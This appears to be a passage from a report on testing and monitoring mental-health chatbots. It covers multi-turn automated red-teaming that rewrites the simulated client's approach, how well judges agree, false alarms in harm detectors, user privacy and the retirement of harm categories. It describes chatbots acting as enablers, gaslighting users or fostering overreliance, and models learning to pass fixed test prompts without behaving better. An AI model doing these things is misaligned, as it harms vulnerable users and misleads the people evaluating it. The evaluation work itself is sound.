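One model plays a client for up to ten exchanges, and another rates how harmful the counsellor's replies are. If the harm is too slight, the program changes the client's approach and tries again, up to five times. All eight chatbots failed more than 91% of these tests. But a severity of 2 out of 5 was enough to count as a failure, and the rating model's instructions label that level "minimal concern". The result shows that a persistent search can find something questionable in almost any chatbot, which is much less alarming than serious harm in 91% of tests.

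Comparing long and short conversations is more useful. When Lee and colleagues limited the test to a single exchange, Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate fell from 98% to 16%. The rate fell partly because the chatbot had fewer chances to fail, but a single-turn test would still have missed most of the failures.

Two human experts checked 100 samples. One of them agreed with the model judge 86.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.327. This expert and the judge both rated most samples as harmful, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. When a model from another company judged the same replies, it agreed with the first judge only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the chatbot.

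The experts agreed least with each other on three enabler combinations. In one example, a client says a friend keeps cancelling plans, and the counsellor wonders whether her feelings are "a bit heightened". Some people would call this gaslighting and others a fair question. A taxonomy can still record the chatbot's role as a detail of the behaviour, without creating 28 separate categories. Labelling a chatbot an enabler requires reading the whole conversation, because letting one remark pass may be harmless.

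### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector looks for a harm that is present in 0.1% of conversations. It catches 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity). Out of 100,000 conversations:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are not harmful, and it flags 5% of these, or 4,995.

The share of alarms that are right is

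90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%.

There are about 55 false alarms for every correct one. Catching more of the harmful conversations would barely help, since only 2% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught all 100. Reducing false alarms would help far more. With a specificity of 99.9%, about 47% of alarms would be correct.

A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks were equally accurate and their errors were independent, 81 correct alarms and about 250 false ones would remain, so 24% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the errors often overlap. Microsoft's classifier was trained mostly on labels produced by the same model that later checks its flags, so both may misclassify the same replies.

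A company's response to an alarm should depend on how much harm it would do if the alarm were false. If only 1.8% of alarms are correct, the company might reasonably have the chatbot ask what the user thinks before giving its own advice, since this does little harm to the 55 people flagged wrongly for each one flagged correctly. Ending the conversation or contacting a relative would be indefensible at that rate. *From Reliance to Overreliance* similarly argues that more intrusive interventions need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify high-stakes ones.

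Counting alarms across all users avoids interrupting anyone, but false alarms can hide a change in the rate of harm. If an update doubled that rate to 0.2%, alarms would rise from 5,085 to 5,170 per 100,000 conversations. They would rise more if the false-alarm rate went from 5% to 5.1%, even if harm stayed the same. Companies therefore need to recheck a sample of alarms after every major update.

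Each recheck intrudes on users' privacy. If staff checked every alarm in this example, they would read 4,995 private conversations in which nothing was wrong. Akpinar and colleagues recommend analysing only the chatbot's replies, validating detectors on synthetic or public data, and deleting results as soon as possible. They also say that nobody should use the detections to judge individual users. These limits are sensible, but a chatbot's replies can also be revealing because they often repeat what the user has told it.

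A pattern like Daniel's is harder to monitor without intruding, because the software has to link one person's conversations over months. *From Reliance to Overreliance* warns that a company could reuse the resulting profile to keep people engaged. One option is to let users turn the monitoring on themselves, see what it has recorded and delete those records.

### From test scores to people's lives

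None of the three projects measured what happened to real users after their conversations. Akpinar and colleagues say the most important next step is to link chatbot behaviour to independently assessed outcomes. MIT Media Lab similarly notes that a chatbot may pass the lab's test for supporting users' agency without making anyone more independent.

Longer transcripts would not close this gap because, as Morrin points out, the patients at greatest risk sometimes say the least. He and his co-authors propose asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could then track their sleep that night and their later behaviour.

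A company could check a test for emotional overreliance by randomly assigning consenting users to two versions of a chatbot, one of which scores much better on the test. After six months, researchers who didn't know which version each person had used would ask about failed attempts to cut down, lost friendships and everyday decisions. If the higher-scoring version left people no better off, the test would probably be measuring the wrong behaviours. This could well happen, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models increased attachment without any detectable damage to health.

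Scores can also lose their meaning over time. Once developers train a chatbot on a fixed set of prompts, it may learn to respond well to those prompts without behaving better elsewhere. Morrin describes this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. To reduce this risk, testers can keep some prompts secret and write new ones regularly.

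### Revising or retiring a category

When the review date arrives, reviewers can keep the entry, revise it, merge it with another or retire it. If they revise the definition, they should apply the old and new versions to the same sample of cases. If the old wording covers 40 of 200 cases and the new wording covers 25, recorded harm would fall by more than a third even though nobody was better off. Publishing both figures lets readers separate the effect of the new wording from any real change in harm.

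Two categories should merge if they nearly always apply to the same people and call for the same response. For example, if every confirmed case of emotional overreliance also involved withdrawal from friends, counting them separately would add little.

A category should be retired when a study produces the finding specified as grounds for removing it, but reviewers need to check that the study was large enough. If 5% of ordinary users and 10% of those with signs of overreliance suffered a serious loss within a year, a study would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of 50 people that found no difference would be a poor reason to remove the category.

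A run of perfect test scores isn't a good reason to retire a category, because a later update can bring the behaviour back. Testers can instead switch to a smaller test and run it less often. Retired categories should stay in a public archive with the reason for their removal, and old incident reports should keep their original labels. If a law or contract refers to a category, the taxonomy's maintainers should announce its retirement well before it takes effect.
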